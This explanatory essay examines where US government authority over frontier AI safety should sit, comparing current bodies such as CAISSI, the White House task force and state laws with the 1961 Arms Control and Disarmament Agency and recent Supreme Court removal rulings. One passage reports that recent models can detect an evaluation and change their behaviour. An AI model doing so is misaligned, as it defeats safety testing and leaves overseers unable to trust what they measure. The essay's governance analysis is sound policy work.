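# Where government authority over frontier AI safety should sit, and what the history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency teaches

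## What government authority over frontier AI consists of and where it sits now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems companies build on them. Governments have begun to test these models for dangerous abilities, and a few have given themselves the power to hold back a model's release. Governments have to decide who should do the testing, who should judge the results, and who should act on them. They can create a separate agency or give the work to an office inside an existing department. The choice affects who hears the findings and who can overrule them.

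*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. Legislators usually want a clearer legal test. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Such thresholds go out of date quickly as the frontier moves, so whoever holds the authority also has to keep deciding which models fall under it.

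### Six tasks under one word

Government authority over AI covers at least six jobs, and a public body may hold some of them without the others.

- Measuring models: finding out what a model can do and how it fails. The everyday parallel is the crash test, in which the US car-safety regulator runs cars with dummies inside into walls, an example that comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
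- Setting standards: turning measurements into guidelines or requirements for everyone. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised in September 2026, lists guidelines and standards among the institute's AI work.
- Deciding on release or a halt: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices before they go on sale, and it had authorised over 1,250 of them by early 2025, according to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.
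- Enforcing rules: the FDA can also order recalls, demand new labels and withdraw an authorisation.
- Advising leaders: in October 2026 a White House task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported.
- Negotiating and verifying agreements with other countries: inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states keep declared nuclear material out of weapons.

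How much control a government has depends on which of these jobs it can do. Rost uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that an overseer be able to observe a company's conduct, make the company justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification falls short. Rost rates the FDA "strong" because it meets all three conditions, but acknowledges that the rating is one analyst's judgment. A government that can only measure AI models can learn something about them and ask the developer to explain, but it can't penalize the developer if the explanation is poor.

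Measuring AI models is also harder than the crash-test comparison suggests. Unlike cars, recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior, Rost notes, and full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs does not solve this problem. The work therefore needs researchers who can devise new tests, rather than inspectors who work from a checklist.

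The other jobs make different demands, so one office won't necessarily be good at all six. A halt order needs a legal basis that will survive a court challenge. An adviser needs to reach the decision-maker before the decision, and a negotiator needs standing with foreign governments. Some of the jobs may also interfere with each other. A developer, for example, could well share less information with a tester who can also fine it.

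### Agencies, units and two kinds of independence

A standalone agency is a body outside any department, with its own head, budget and staff. The US Environmental Protection Agency is one, and its administrator does not report to a cabinet secretary. An embedded unit is an office inside a department, called the host department, and its head reports to that department's chief. The FDA is an embedded unit whose host is the Department of Health and Human Services. The car-safety regulator is another, hosted by the Department of Transportation.

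Those two examples suggest that a separate agency isn't necessarily stronger than an office inside a department, though people often assume it is. The FDA is part of a larger department and can still keep a product off the market. Congress could also create a standalone agency with no power except to write reports. Where a body sits and what the law lets it do are separate decisions, although people who propose new AI agencies often make both at once.

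The word "independent" causes confusion in this debate because it has two meanings. One is separation from other departments. The Environmental Protection Agency has this because its administrator does not work for the Secretary of Energy or Commerce, though the President can dismiss the administrator at will. The other is insulation from the President or government of the day. For example, the Federal Reserve Act lets a President dismiss a governor of the central bank only "for cause". Lawyers call this kind of rule removal protection, meaning that an official can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to grant it.

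Many American agencies have separation without insulation. A body can also be called independent when it has neither. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the US government's AI testing centre as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". A division of a department has no separation, almost by definition, and this one has little insulation, given that its new director lost the job within days in April 2026.

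### The bodies that hold the work as of December 2026

That centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Commerce Department founded it under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it CAISI in 2025 and gave it its present name in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, so the name does not limit the centre to machines cleverer than people. CAISSI assesses the safety of new models on a budget of $10 million a year. Its acting director is also the head of NIST, its parent institute.

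CAISSI has had little basis in law. A department can close an office that exists only by its own decision, or change the office's purpose. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre, then still called CAISI, into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's place in the hierarchy has also been shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account in The Information of a plan to put three of its senior officials under two White House officials.

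The White House has its own body, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it on 4 October 2026, with the task of coordinating federal AI work. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is neither a standalone agency nor an embedded unit. It is a committee of officials who have other jobs, and it has a short clock: AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Gold dates the start of that window to the adoption of the group's charter on 15 October, which would put its end in mid-February 2027. The risk report that the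 group commissioned covers three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those with both civilian and harmful uses
- model control and accountability

So far the task force has relied on persuasion. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would therefore stick to self-regulation. The tone has since hardened a little. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force, as it began work, told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that it would not tolerate "a failure to take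 responsibility". In early December its chairs and the companies' leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding, according to the Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and that control standards and board reviews have January deadlines.

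Dates make the companies' promises easier to check, but ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The arrangement looks weaker than third-party verification, in which licensed or accredited private bodies test or audit developers under government oversight. For now, the accord leaves the decision to release a model in the United States to the company that built it.

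Some American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety, while the federal government has sought voluntary commitments. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and the Attorney General handles penalties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, so private firms will do much of the checking there.

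In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does this work. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, but some writers, including Rost, still use the old name. Its main task is measurement, and Rost classes it as a system of pre-deployment evaluation.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, inside the directorate-general for digital policy, and it has by far the strongest legal backing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider that refuses.

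None of these bodies is a standalone agency. Governments in Washington, London, Brussels and the state capitals have all worked through existing departments or, for the task force, a committee of serving officials. Speed is probably a large part of the reason, since a minister can open an office in weeks and a new agency generally needs a statute. Several of the bodies evaluate models, but only the Commission has a clear power to pull a general-purpose model from the market, and none exists mainly to negotiate with foreign governments.

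The World Internet Conference report found a similar pattern across 24 countries, which it scored on 22 indicators using public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation and weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public documents may overstate or understate a country's preparedness, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the gap is plausible because opening an office is easier than equipping it to examine a frontier model.

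### The arms control precedent and four tests

None of these frontier AI cases is a standalone agency, so people who design AI institutions look to older agencies. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, or ACDA, was a small federal agency from 1961 until 1999, when its functions moved into the State Department. It conducted and coordinated research for arms control policy, and it prepared for and managed American participation in international negotiations, according to the National Archives' *Records of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. In the terms above, it measured a little, advised a good deal and negotiated, but it could not halt a weapons programme. It never had insulation, and it had separation only in part, because its director ran a distinct agency but took direction from the Secretary of State.

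ACDA is an appealing case to study because the US government built a dangerous technology through some of its richest departments and, in the middle of the Cold War, set up a separate agency to argue for restraint. The agency's history runs from founding to merger, so we can ask what its separate status achieved and what was lost afterwards. Its records are hard to search because it kept no central filing system, and researchers have to work out which office handled a subject before they can look for the papers. A larger difficulty with the comparison is that governments commissioned and owned the missiles, while private companies own the AI models.

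ACDA and the AI bodies can both be tested for four qualities. The most familiar is independence, which needs one test for separation and another for insulation.

Access is the ability of an agency's head to put a view to decision-makers in time to affect the decision. In Washington this largely means a seat on the interagency committees, usually run by White House staff, where departments settle a common position. Access can conflict with independence. Critics of CAISSI's new link to the White House fear political interference with its findings, while others expect the link to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could be right.

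To have expertise, a government body needs skilled staff, the money to keep them, and enough access to the models to form its own judgment. Otherwise it will end up repeating what developers tell it. Rost treats the ability to evaluate a system independently as a condition of every other kind of oversight, and argues that this condition becomes harder to meet as the system's abilities outgrow the overseer's.

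Freedom from capture is the hardest of the four to observe. An agency is captured when its work steadily shifts towards the interests of a group it is meant to check. The AI industry is the most obvious source of that pressure, but a host department can also exert it. The department may have a mission conflict, meaning two goals that clash, such as promoting an industry and policing it. The Commerce Department exists in large part to help American companies grow and sell abroad, while CAISI, which it hosts, is supposed to find faults in some of their most valuable products.

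## Why the United States created a separate arms control agency in 1961

Before 1961, President Eisenhower had tried placing arms control first in the White House and then in the State Department. In 1955 he made Harold Stassen, a former governor and frequent presidential candidate, his special assistant for disarmament. The post gave Stassen direct access to the President. This helped the administration produce a range of new arms control measures over the next two years and give the subject more public attention than it had received since the first days of the nuclear age, according to *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization equal to the task* (Goodby and Koplow, 2021).

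The arrangement broke down because Stassen and the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, were both running part of foreign policy. In Senate subcommittee testimony titled *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, former ACDA official Graham (2008) blamed the post's failure on "serious conflicts" with Dulles and his department. During the London disarmament talks of 1957, Stassen handed the Soviet delegate an informal paper on American positions before the allies had agreed to it. Dulles was furious, and Stassen left the job early the next year. Stassen could persuade the President, but abroad he had to work through diplomats who answered to Dulles.

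The second attempt grew out of a study that Eisenhower requested in late 1959. George Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, wanted an arms control policy office inside the Executive Office of the President, with the State Department doing all the negotiating. Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, wanted the whole operation in his department. The Defense Department backed Herter, and he persuaded Eisenhower, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In September 1960 the State Department announced the US Disarmament Administration, whose head would report directly to the Secretary.

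A *Briefing Paper for the President's Press Conference* (1960) gave the accelerating technology of modern weapons as the reason for the reform. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist who joined the new body, recalled a more political reason in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy. Senator John F. Kennedy was attacking the administration for doing too little for peace, and Eisenhower wanted an answer before the election. A separate agency needed a statute, which Congress could not pass in time, so Eisenhower settled for a semi-autonomous office of 40 or 50 people inside the State Department. Sonnenfeldt resisted his transfer there because he thought disarmament was going nowhere, but his superiors told him he had better go. The two motives are compatible, but the political one better explains the timing.

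The resulting unit had a grand name but was embedded in the State Department. Goodby, a former staff member, calls it "effectively a bureau of the State Department" in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, a memoir and analysis. The unit lasted about a year. After Kennedy won the election, he asked John J. McCloy, a Republican who had been High Commissioner in postwar Germany, to design something permanent.

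### The case for a separate agency, and the replies

McCloy spent five months on the study and consulted the Secretaries of State and Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons. In June 1961 Kennedy sent Congress a draft bill, arguing in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker of the House* (1961) that the work needed more people, a wider range of skills and more authority. McCloy defended the bill before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 14 August (*Statement of John J. McCloy before Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, 1961).

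Part of the case for a separate agency was that disarmament required technical expertise diplomats didn't usually have. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, testified that disarmament raised "a wealth of technical, scientific, and military problems", many of them outside his department's formal concerns. In the talks on a nuclear test ban, for example, negotiators had to know whether a seismograph could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and whether it would register the blast at all if the bomb went off in a large cavern.

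A sceptic could answer that the State Department should have hired the scientists it lacked. It had already asked Congress for money for disarmament studies and consultants in 1960, and Herter's new office could recruit from outside government. Other agencies also had relevant experts. In the CIA's *Draft Bill 'To Establish a United States Disarmament Agency'* (1961), a memo on McCloy's proposal, the head of scientific intelligence noted that the CIA was already studying how to inspect test sites.

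Goodby and Koplow reply that the State Department moves its career staff through very different assignments, which produces broad diplomats but gives specialists little reason to stay. They were arguing for a new agency in 2021, so they had a position to defend, but Goodby also reports that ACDA soon recruited a first-class team of scientists of a kind the State Department lacked. This is decent evidence for gathering the experts in one place and giving them a career, but weaker evidence for taking them out of the department, since a well-funded bureau with a sympathetic Secretary might have achieved the same thing.

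The argument from mission conflict does favour a separate agency. The State Department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries, and arms control often requires upsetting them. An official who presses Pakistan over its nuclear programme, or accuses Russia of breaking a treaty, makes work harder for the colleagues responsible for relations with that country. Graham thought those colleagues would usually win the argument inside the department, and he called this the fundamental reason for keeping the agency out of it. However, he was speaking 47 years later, his examples suit later decades better than 1961, and the remarks he quotes from Rusk are about expertise rather than mission conflict.

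Still, the conflict was real at the time. Goodby recalls that parts of the State Department were preoccupied with a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, and worried about how a test ban would affect West Germany's standing in the alliance. Those concerns were legitimate, and they strengthen the case against a separate agency, because somebody has to weigh arms control against alliances and the Secretary of State is the obvious person to do it. Separation also had a drawback that its supporters seldom mention. When ACDA absorbed Herter's office, most of the State Department officials who favoured a test ban left the department, which presumably became harder to persuade.

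Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense, worried about who would want to work in an agency with a single cause. He told Congress that it could become "a Mecca for a wide variety of screwballs" and become known as "a sort of bureau of beatniks". *ACDA*, an essay by Krepon, an arms control analyst who once worked at the agency, presents this as testimony against creating it. The remarks could also be read as a friendly warning about staffing, because Lovett said such an outcome would be "a great pity" and later joined the agency's advisory committee.

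The jibe makes a serious point, because people who care about a mission will apply to the agency devoted to it, and officials elsewhere can then dismiss their advice as predictable. Goodby and Koplow report that ACDA's later critics complained more politely that it wanted "arms control for the sake of arms control". A small agency with few formal powers depends heavily on its reputation for judgment. Kennedy tried to protect that reputation by appointing William Foster, a Republican businessman and former Deputy Secretary of Defense, as the first director. This helped, but the next President could choose a different kind of director.

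The remaining argument was that the President should hear the arms controllers' views directly. By Graham's account, McCloy said in effect that arms control was too important to be "buried in the State Department". A Secretary who has reconciled the views of his bureaus will usually bring the President one recommendation, so the President may never learn what the arms controllers wanted. Kennedy's letter therefore proposed that the director have direct access to him and attend every meeting of the National Security Council, the President's main forum for foreign and defence policy, that dealt with disarmament. The director would have to tell the Secretary of State when he had advised the President and what he had said. That condition looks like a lesson from Stassen, because it let the director advise the President without surprising the Secretary.

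A new agency could make American policy clearer or, by adding another voice, more confused. In *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*, a speech on the Senate floor, Senator Edmund Muskie (1961) complained that agencies had disagreed about disarmament, that nobody coordinated them, and that the country had often looked indecisive in negotiations as a result. He concluded that the new body should work under the direction of the Secretary of State. McCloy had also described this disorder, but he wanted the agency to be more independent than Muskie did.

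Goodby thought the direct line was valuable, but only if the President was willing to protect the agency's right to give independent advice and the agency's leaders resisted pressure from larger departments. Congress could not ensure either condition. The argument from access is therefore good when the President already wants to hear the arms control view, but considerably weaker otherwise.

### The House bill, the Senate bill and the compromise

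The two chambers disagreed on how far to separate the agency from the State Department. In *John Jay McCloy, 1985 March* (1985), an interview with the Secretary's son, Richard Rusk, McCloy remembered "a good bit of dispute" over this. The Senate passed its bill on 8 September. Negotiators from both chambers then wrote a common text, which they published on 23 September as the conference report on the House of Representatives' *Arms control and disarmament act* (1961). The October newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists quoted the negotiators' comparison of the two bills (FAS, 1961). Kennedy signed the final text, the U.S. Congress' *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961), on 26 September.

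| Version | Name of the body | Position of its head |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's proposal, June | US Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security | Director under the President and the Secretary of State, with direct access to the President |
| House bill | US Arms Control Agency | Director with "independent status in important respects" and a close relationship to the Secretary |
| Senate bill | US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security | An Under Secretary of State, under the Secretary's supervision and direction |
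| Final Act | US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Director, principal adviser to both the Secretary and the President, with primary responsibility under the Secretary's direction |

Graham says that the House version prevailed. The conferees called their text a compromise, and the newsletter's headline described the agency as quasi-independent. Graham is right about the agency being a separate body, since ACDA got its own director, who was not a State Department officer. But the Senate got a good part of what it wanted on the director's freedom of action. The Act placed the director's "primary responsibility" for arms control under the direction of the Secretary of State, and gave the director no explicit right to see the President alone.

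The director thus had two superiors. *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, a reference entry, calls this arrangement a "dual hat". The director carried out research under the President's direction, but negotiated under the Secretary's direction and communicated with American diplomats in the Secretary's name. Even when creating a new office within ACDA, the director acted under the Secretary's direction.

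Congress gave the agency a broad research mandate covering 13 subjects, including methods of detecting nuclear tests, the danger of war by accident or miscalculation, and the economic effects of disarmament on industry. The director could commission studies from universities and companies and coordinate other departments' research. He also had to plan inspection systems for any treaty that came out of the agency's negotiations. Congress authorised up to $10 million, with no deadline for spending it.

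The limits are just as important for judging what a separate agency could do:

- The director's power over weapons programmes stopped at recommendations.
- The President appointed the director with the Senate's consent, for no fixed term and without removal protection.
- The seat at National Security Council meetings that Kennedy had promised does not appear in the Act.
- If the director disagreed with another department on a major matter, the President was "authorized" to set up a procedure for hearing the director's view. Nothing obliged him to do so.

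### Was the statute a bargain with the agency's opponents?

The political scientist Terry Moe offered a general explanation for laws like this one in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). He argued that nobody designs American agencies purely to work well. Many people can block a bill, so its supporters have to bargain with opponents, who ask for features that will weaken the agency or let them watch it. The supporters also know they may lose the next election, so they try to protect the agency with detailed rules and insulation from political control, even where this makes it clumsier. Presidents resist much of this because they want agencies they can direct.

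Amy Zegart adapted the argument to national security in "Flawed by Design" (1999), using the histories of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council system. Interest groups are weaker in that field and most legislators have less to gain from it, so she treated the President and the existing departments as the main actors. Departments defend their authority, and they can do so while officials are drafting the proposal, before Congress sees it.

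ACDA is a fairly good case for distinguishing an agency's original features from later concessions, because some of the earlier drafts and comments survive. If Kennedy proposed a feature in June, opponents in Congress did not win it as a concession in September. The Secretary of State's authority over the director was largely the idea of the agency's supporters, though it can look like a defeat for them. Kennedy's letter did not ask for power over weapons programmes, so Congress did not remove that either.

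Some features do fit Moe's account. Kennedy had proposed a "Disarmament Agency", and Sonnenfeldt recalled that members of Congress who found disarmament "kooky" added the words "Arms Control" to the name. He also said that Congress wanted an advisory committee to keep "peaceniks" from filling the agency. Under the Act, the committee could have up to 15 members and could advise the President and the Secretary directly, bypassing the director. But it could not block anything, and the President chose its members. With McCloy as chairman and Lovett as a member, the committee probably protected the agency at least as much as it restrained it.

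The Act's ban on unilateral disarmament looks like another gesture to the sceptics. It barred any action under the Act that would oblige the United States to disarm or reduce its forces, except through a treaty or further legislation. The supporters gave up very little, because the director already had no power to impose such an obligation.

Security rules may have been a greater burden. The U.S. Congress required background and loyalty investigations of employees, consultants, advisers and contractors, under standards at least as strict as those of the most restrictive agency in government. Any case with signs of doubtful loyalty would go to the FBI. The rules clearly reflected suspicion, but ACDA's staff would also handle nuclear secrets, and the conferees said that their procedure resembled the one in the Atomic Energy Act. They also dropped a requirement for full investigations of contractors'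 staff on unclassified work. According to FAS, such an investigation could cost $800 a person and take up to nine months.

Zegart's version explains some of the less conspicuous clauses. ACDA could borrow another agency's staff or facilities only with that agency's consent. The Atomic Energy Commission still controlled access to its restricted data, and had to be satisfied with ACDA's security procedures before granting it. The consent rule was in the draft bill by May 1961, when the CIA reviewed it, noted the rule and found the bill satisfactory. A department has little reason to oppose a coordinating agency that needs its permission. But such consent rules are common in American government, so the clause does not prove that anyone bargained for it.

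The theory explains Rusk's behaviour less well. He ran the department that stood to lose people and authority, yet he testified in favour of the bill. A year earlier Herter had fought for the same authority and won, with the Defense Department's help. The State Department's interests hardly changed between 1960 and 1961, but the President did, and Kennedy had campaigned on the issue. Presidential commitment therefore explains the difference better than departmental self-interest. Zegart's theory allows for presidential influence, but an observer in 1960 could not have used it to predict whether the next president would support a separate agency.

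Both versions also largely leave out skill and luck. Kennedy gave little direct help at first, and didn't tell Democratic leaders that the bill was a priority until midsummer. Meanwhile McCloy and his staff visited every member of Congress they thought mattered, and kept notes on nearly all of them. McCloy also recruited war heroes to lobby, and in a 1985 interview he credited them with the bill's passage. On 8 September, Senator Barry Goldwater moved to delete the agency's authority to conduct, support or coordinate disarmament studies. The Senate rejected his amendment by 46 votes to 43, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177* (1961). If two senators had changed sides, the Senate bill would have lost the research role that Rusk's argument about expertise depended on.

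The director's lack of a fixed term or protection from removal is the hardest feature of the 1961 Act to explain. Moe would expect supporters who feared a hostile later President to ask for one or the other, and arms control had enough enemies to justify the fear. His defenders can plausibly answer that Kennedy wanted an adviser he could control, and that the Constitution makes negotiating treaties the President's job. But if they can attribute any clause to the supporters, the opponents or the President, the theory is difficult to prove wrong. The protections that Kennedy described in June were mostly promises about how he would treat his own director. A later President could keep the director out of the National Security Council, ignore the director's advice or appoint someone who opposed arms control without breaking the Act.

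## Independence from other departments and independence from the President

ACDA's director ran his own agency, but the President could dismiss him at any time. A body can therefore have some separation from other departments without being insulated from the President. Both kinds of independence come in degrees, and both depend on who can dismiss the body's head, give the body instructions, set its budget and approve what it publishes. The body lacks separation if the head of a department can do these things, and it lacks insulation if the President can, either in person or through White House staff.

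An agency can have either kind of independence without the other. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is separate from other departments but not insulated from the President. It is rarer for a body to be insulated from the President while sitting inside a department. In the working paper *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2013), the political scientist Jennifer Selin found six bodies that sat inside departments but whose members had removal protection. One was the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over benefits paid by its own department. Its members have a clear case for protection because they may have to rule against the government that employs them.

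| Body | Separation | Insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Full: outside any department, with its own budget | Strong: staggered 14-year terms, removal only for cause |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Full: outside any department | Moderate until June 2026, weak since: the President can now dismiss members at will |
| EPA | Full: outside any department | Very weak: one administrator, whom the President can dismiss at will |
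| ACDA | Partial: its own head and staff, but the Secretary of State directed much of the director's work | None: no fixed term and no removal protection |
| CAISSI | None: part of NIST, inside the Commerce Department | Very weak: its director lost the job within days in April 2026 |

These placements are based mostly on the law, and practice can differ. The FTC's chairman, for instance, sits on the White House's AI task force, which suggests limited independence from the President.

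### How scholars measure independence

Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz concluded in "Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)" (2013) that agencies lie along a continuum of independence. Lawyers had long treated removal protection, which limits the President's power to fire an agency's leaders, as the mark of an independent agency. Datla and Revesz found that neither this nor any other single feature was common to every agency called independent. They examined seven features, including fixed terms, multi-member boards, party balance and the power to go to court without the Justice Department, and found that some ordinary executive agencies had several of them.

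The Federal Communications Commission's statute does not protect members from removal, but earlier presidents assumed that the members' fixed terms gave them some protection, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*. The commission's independence from the President therefore depended on an assumption that a President could abandon without changing the law.

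In the published version of her paper, Selin (2015) quantified the idea of a continuum by recording 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies. She counted both separate agencies and bureaus inside departments, provided both Congress and the President recognised them as distinct. In the working paper, she took the features from the laws in force in 2013 rather than from each agency's founding statute, because Congress keeps amending these laws. It had changed the Energy Department's statute more than 40 times since 1977.

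Nobody can observe independence directly, so Selin used a Bayesian latent variable model. Such a model treats independence as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the features that tend to occur together. It can give some features more weight than others, and it reports how uncertain each estimate is. Selin estimated two scores for each agency:

- Limits on choosing and removing the decision-makers. Fixed and staggered terms raise this score, as do rules on expertise, party and conflicts of interest. The members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, must be respected experts in nuclear safety, with no significant financial ties to the Energy Department or its contractors.
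- Limits on political review of the agency's policy. An agency is harder to steer if it can issue rules without White House clearance, go to court with its own lawyers, or spend money that Congress does not appropriate each year.

Selin's two dimensions of agency independence both mainly concern insulation from political pressure, whether from Congress or the President, rather than separation from other departments. A bureau's place inside a department is one feature among many. Selin found that the usual focus on boards, fixed terms and removal protection may hide important differences between agencies, because freedom from policy review also affects how much politicians can influence an agency.

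By these criteria, CAISSI would probably score near the bottom for independence from both other departments and the President. It has no board or protected director, and it depends on its department for money. The scores can also become outdated quickly. A 2025 executive order extended White House review of regulations to many independent agencies, so an agency could lose some of its independence from the President without any action by Congress.

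### The end of Humphrey's Executor

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair competition. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three members may come from one party. The law let the President remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

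That case began with a similar dismissal. President Franklin Roosevelt removed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because he wanted people who supported his programme. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the executor. It held that the FTC's work resembled that of a court and a legislature and involved no part of the executive power, so Congress could protect its members from such dismissals. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

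In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who needs subordinates because nobody can carry out the laws alone. In his view, subordinates use the President's power rather than their own, so the President must answer to the voters for their actions and can do so only if he can dismiss those subordinates.

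Roberts cited the first Congress, which, when it created the first departments in 1789, treated removal as a power the President already had. He also cited *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court upheld the dismissal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, despite a law that required the Senate's consent. He treated *Humphrey's Executor* as a departure from this view that later cases had already left with little force.

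The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. The Court classed all three powers as executive and said more generally that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out an instruction from Congress against private parties. That test would almost certainly cover an AI agency that licensed developers, blocked a model's release or imposed fines.

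Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and the presidents had worked the matter out between them for some 140 years. She accepted that officials should answer to the President, but thought that stability and impartiality could matter more in some kinds of work. Roberts doubted that insulating an agency from the President made it impartial, and thought it often just made the agency more obedient to Congress.

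The justices also disagreed about what Alexander Hamilton meant when he called the commissioners who settled Revolutionary War debts "distinct and Independant Officers". Sotomayor, in dissent, inferred that the President could not remove them. Roberts answered that Hamilton meant they were independent of the Treasury, not of the President.

Even if the dissent had prevailed, Congress probably could not have protected ACDA's director from removal by the President. Sotomayor wrote that Humphrey's Executor would still let the Court strike down a law that kept the President from his own constitutional duties in areas such as war and foreign affairs. The director negotiated with foreign governments, so he would have been a poor candidate for protection under either view, as would anyone who negotiates AI agreements abroad.

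Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but pointed out that the President now controls the independent agencies' broad powers to make rules and judge disputes. Congress may have granted those powers because it believed the President would not control them. If it tries to take them back, the President can veto the bill, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Legislators deciding whether to give an AI agency the power to halt a model therefore have to consider how a President they distrust would use it.

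The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect specialist judges, such as those of the Tax Court, or officials who exercise no executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court also did not rule on "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects disputes over whether the agencies' past decisions still stand. In earlier cases the Court struck out the removal clause and kept the rest of the statute, which suggests that most agencies will keep their powers.

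### The Federal Reserve and the search for an AI exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She was the first governor any President had tried to fire in the central bank's 111-year history.

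The majority held that courts can review a President's claim to have cause, and that the cause must be reasonably serious. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook met that standard. She won at this stage because the President had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond.

The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the Federal Reserve's governors from removal. Justice Thomas disputed it in dissent, and the majority responded by citing the history of earlier national banks. The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, under directors who answered only to private stockholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the President appointed and could remove only five of the 25 directors. Hamilton had feared that even suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a national bank's credit. The Court concluded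 that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians.

Hamilton's argument could apply to an AI agency. Customers, foreign governments and rival developers would trust a testing body's finding that a model is safe much less if they suspected that the White House had dictated it. This is a good reason to insulate the agency from the President, but the Court relied on the banks' history as well as on the usefulness of independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices may look for precedents from the founding era when they judge other agencies.

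The closest such precedent for a testing body may be the Mint Board of 1792, whose members checked that new coins contained the right amount of gold and silver. One member was the Chief Justice, whom no President could remove from the bench. Sotomayor cited the board as an early example of partial independence. Roberts replied that the President could still have removed any member from the board, so even this precedent does little to support an AI agency's independence.

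The vote count also gives little reason to expect another exception. Three of the five justices who protected Cook had dissented in Slaughter, so the exception depended on Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, who joined both majorities. Both tied it to the special position of the central bank. Justice Barrett, who dissented in Cook, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and is unlikely to welcome another exception.

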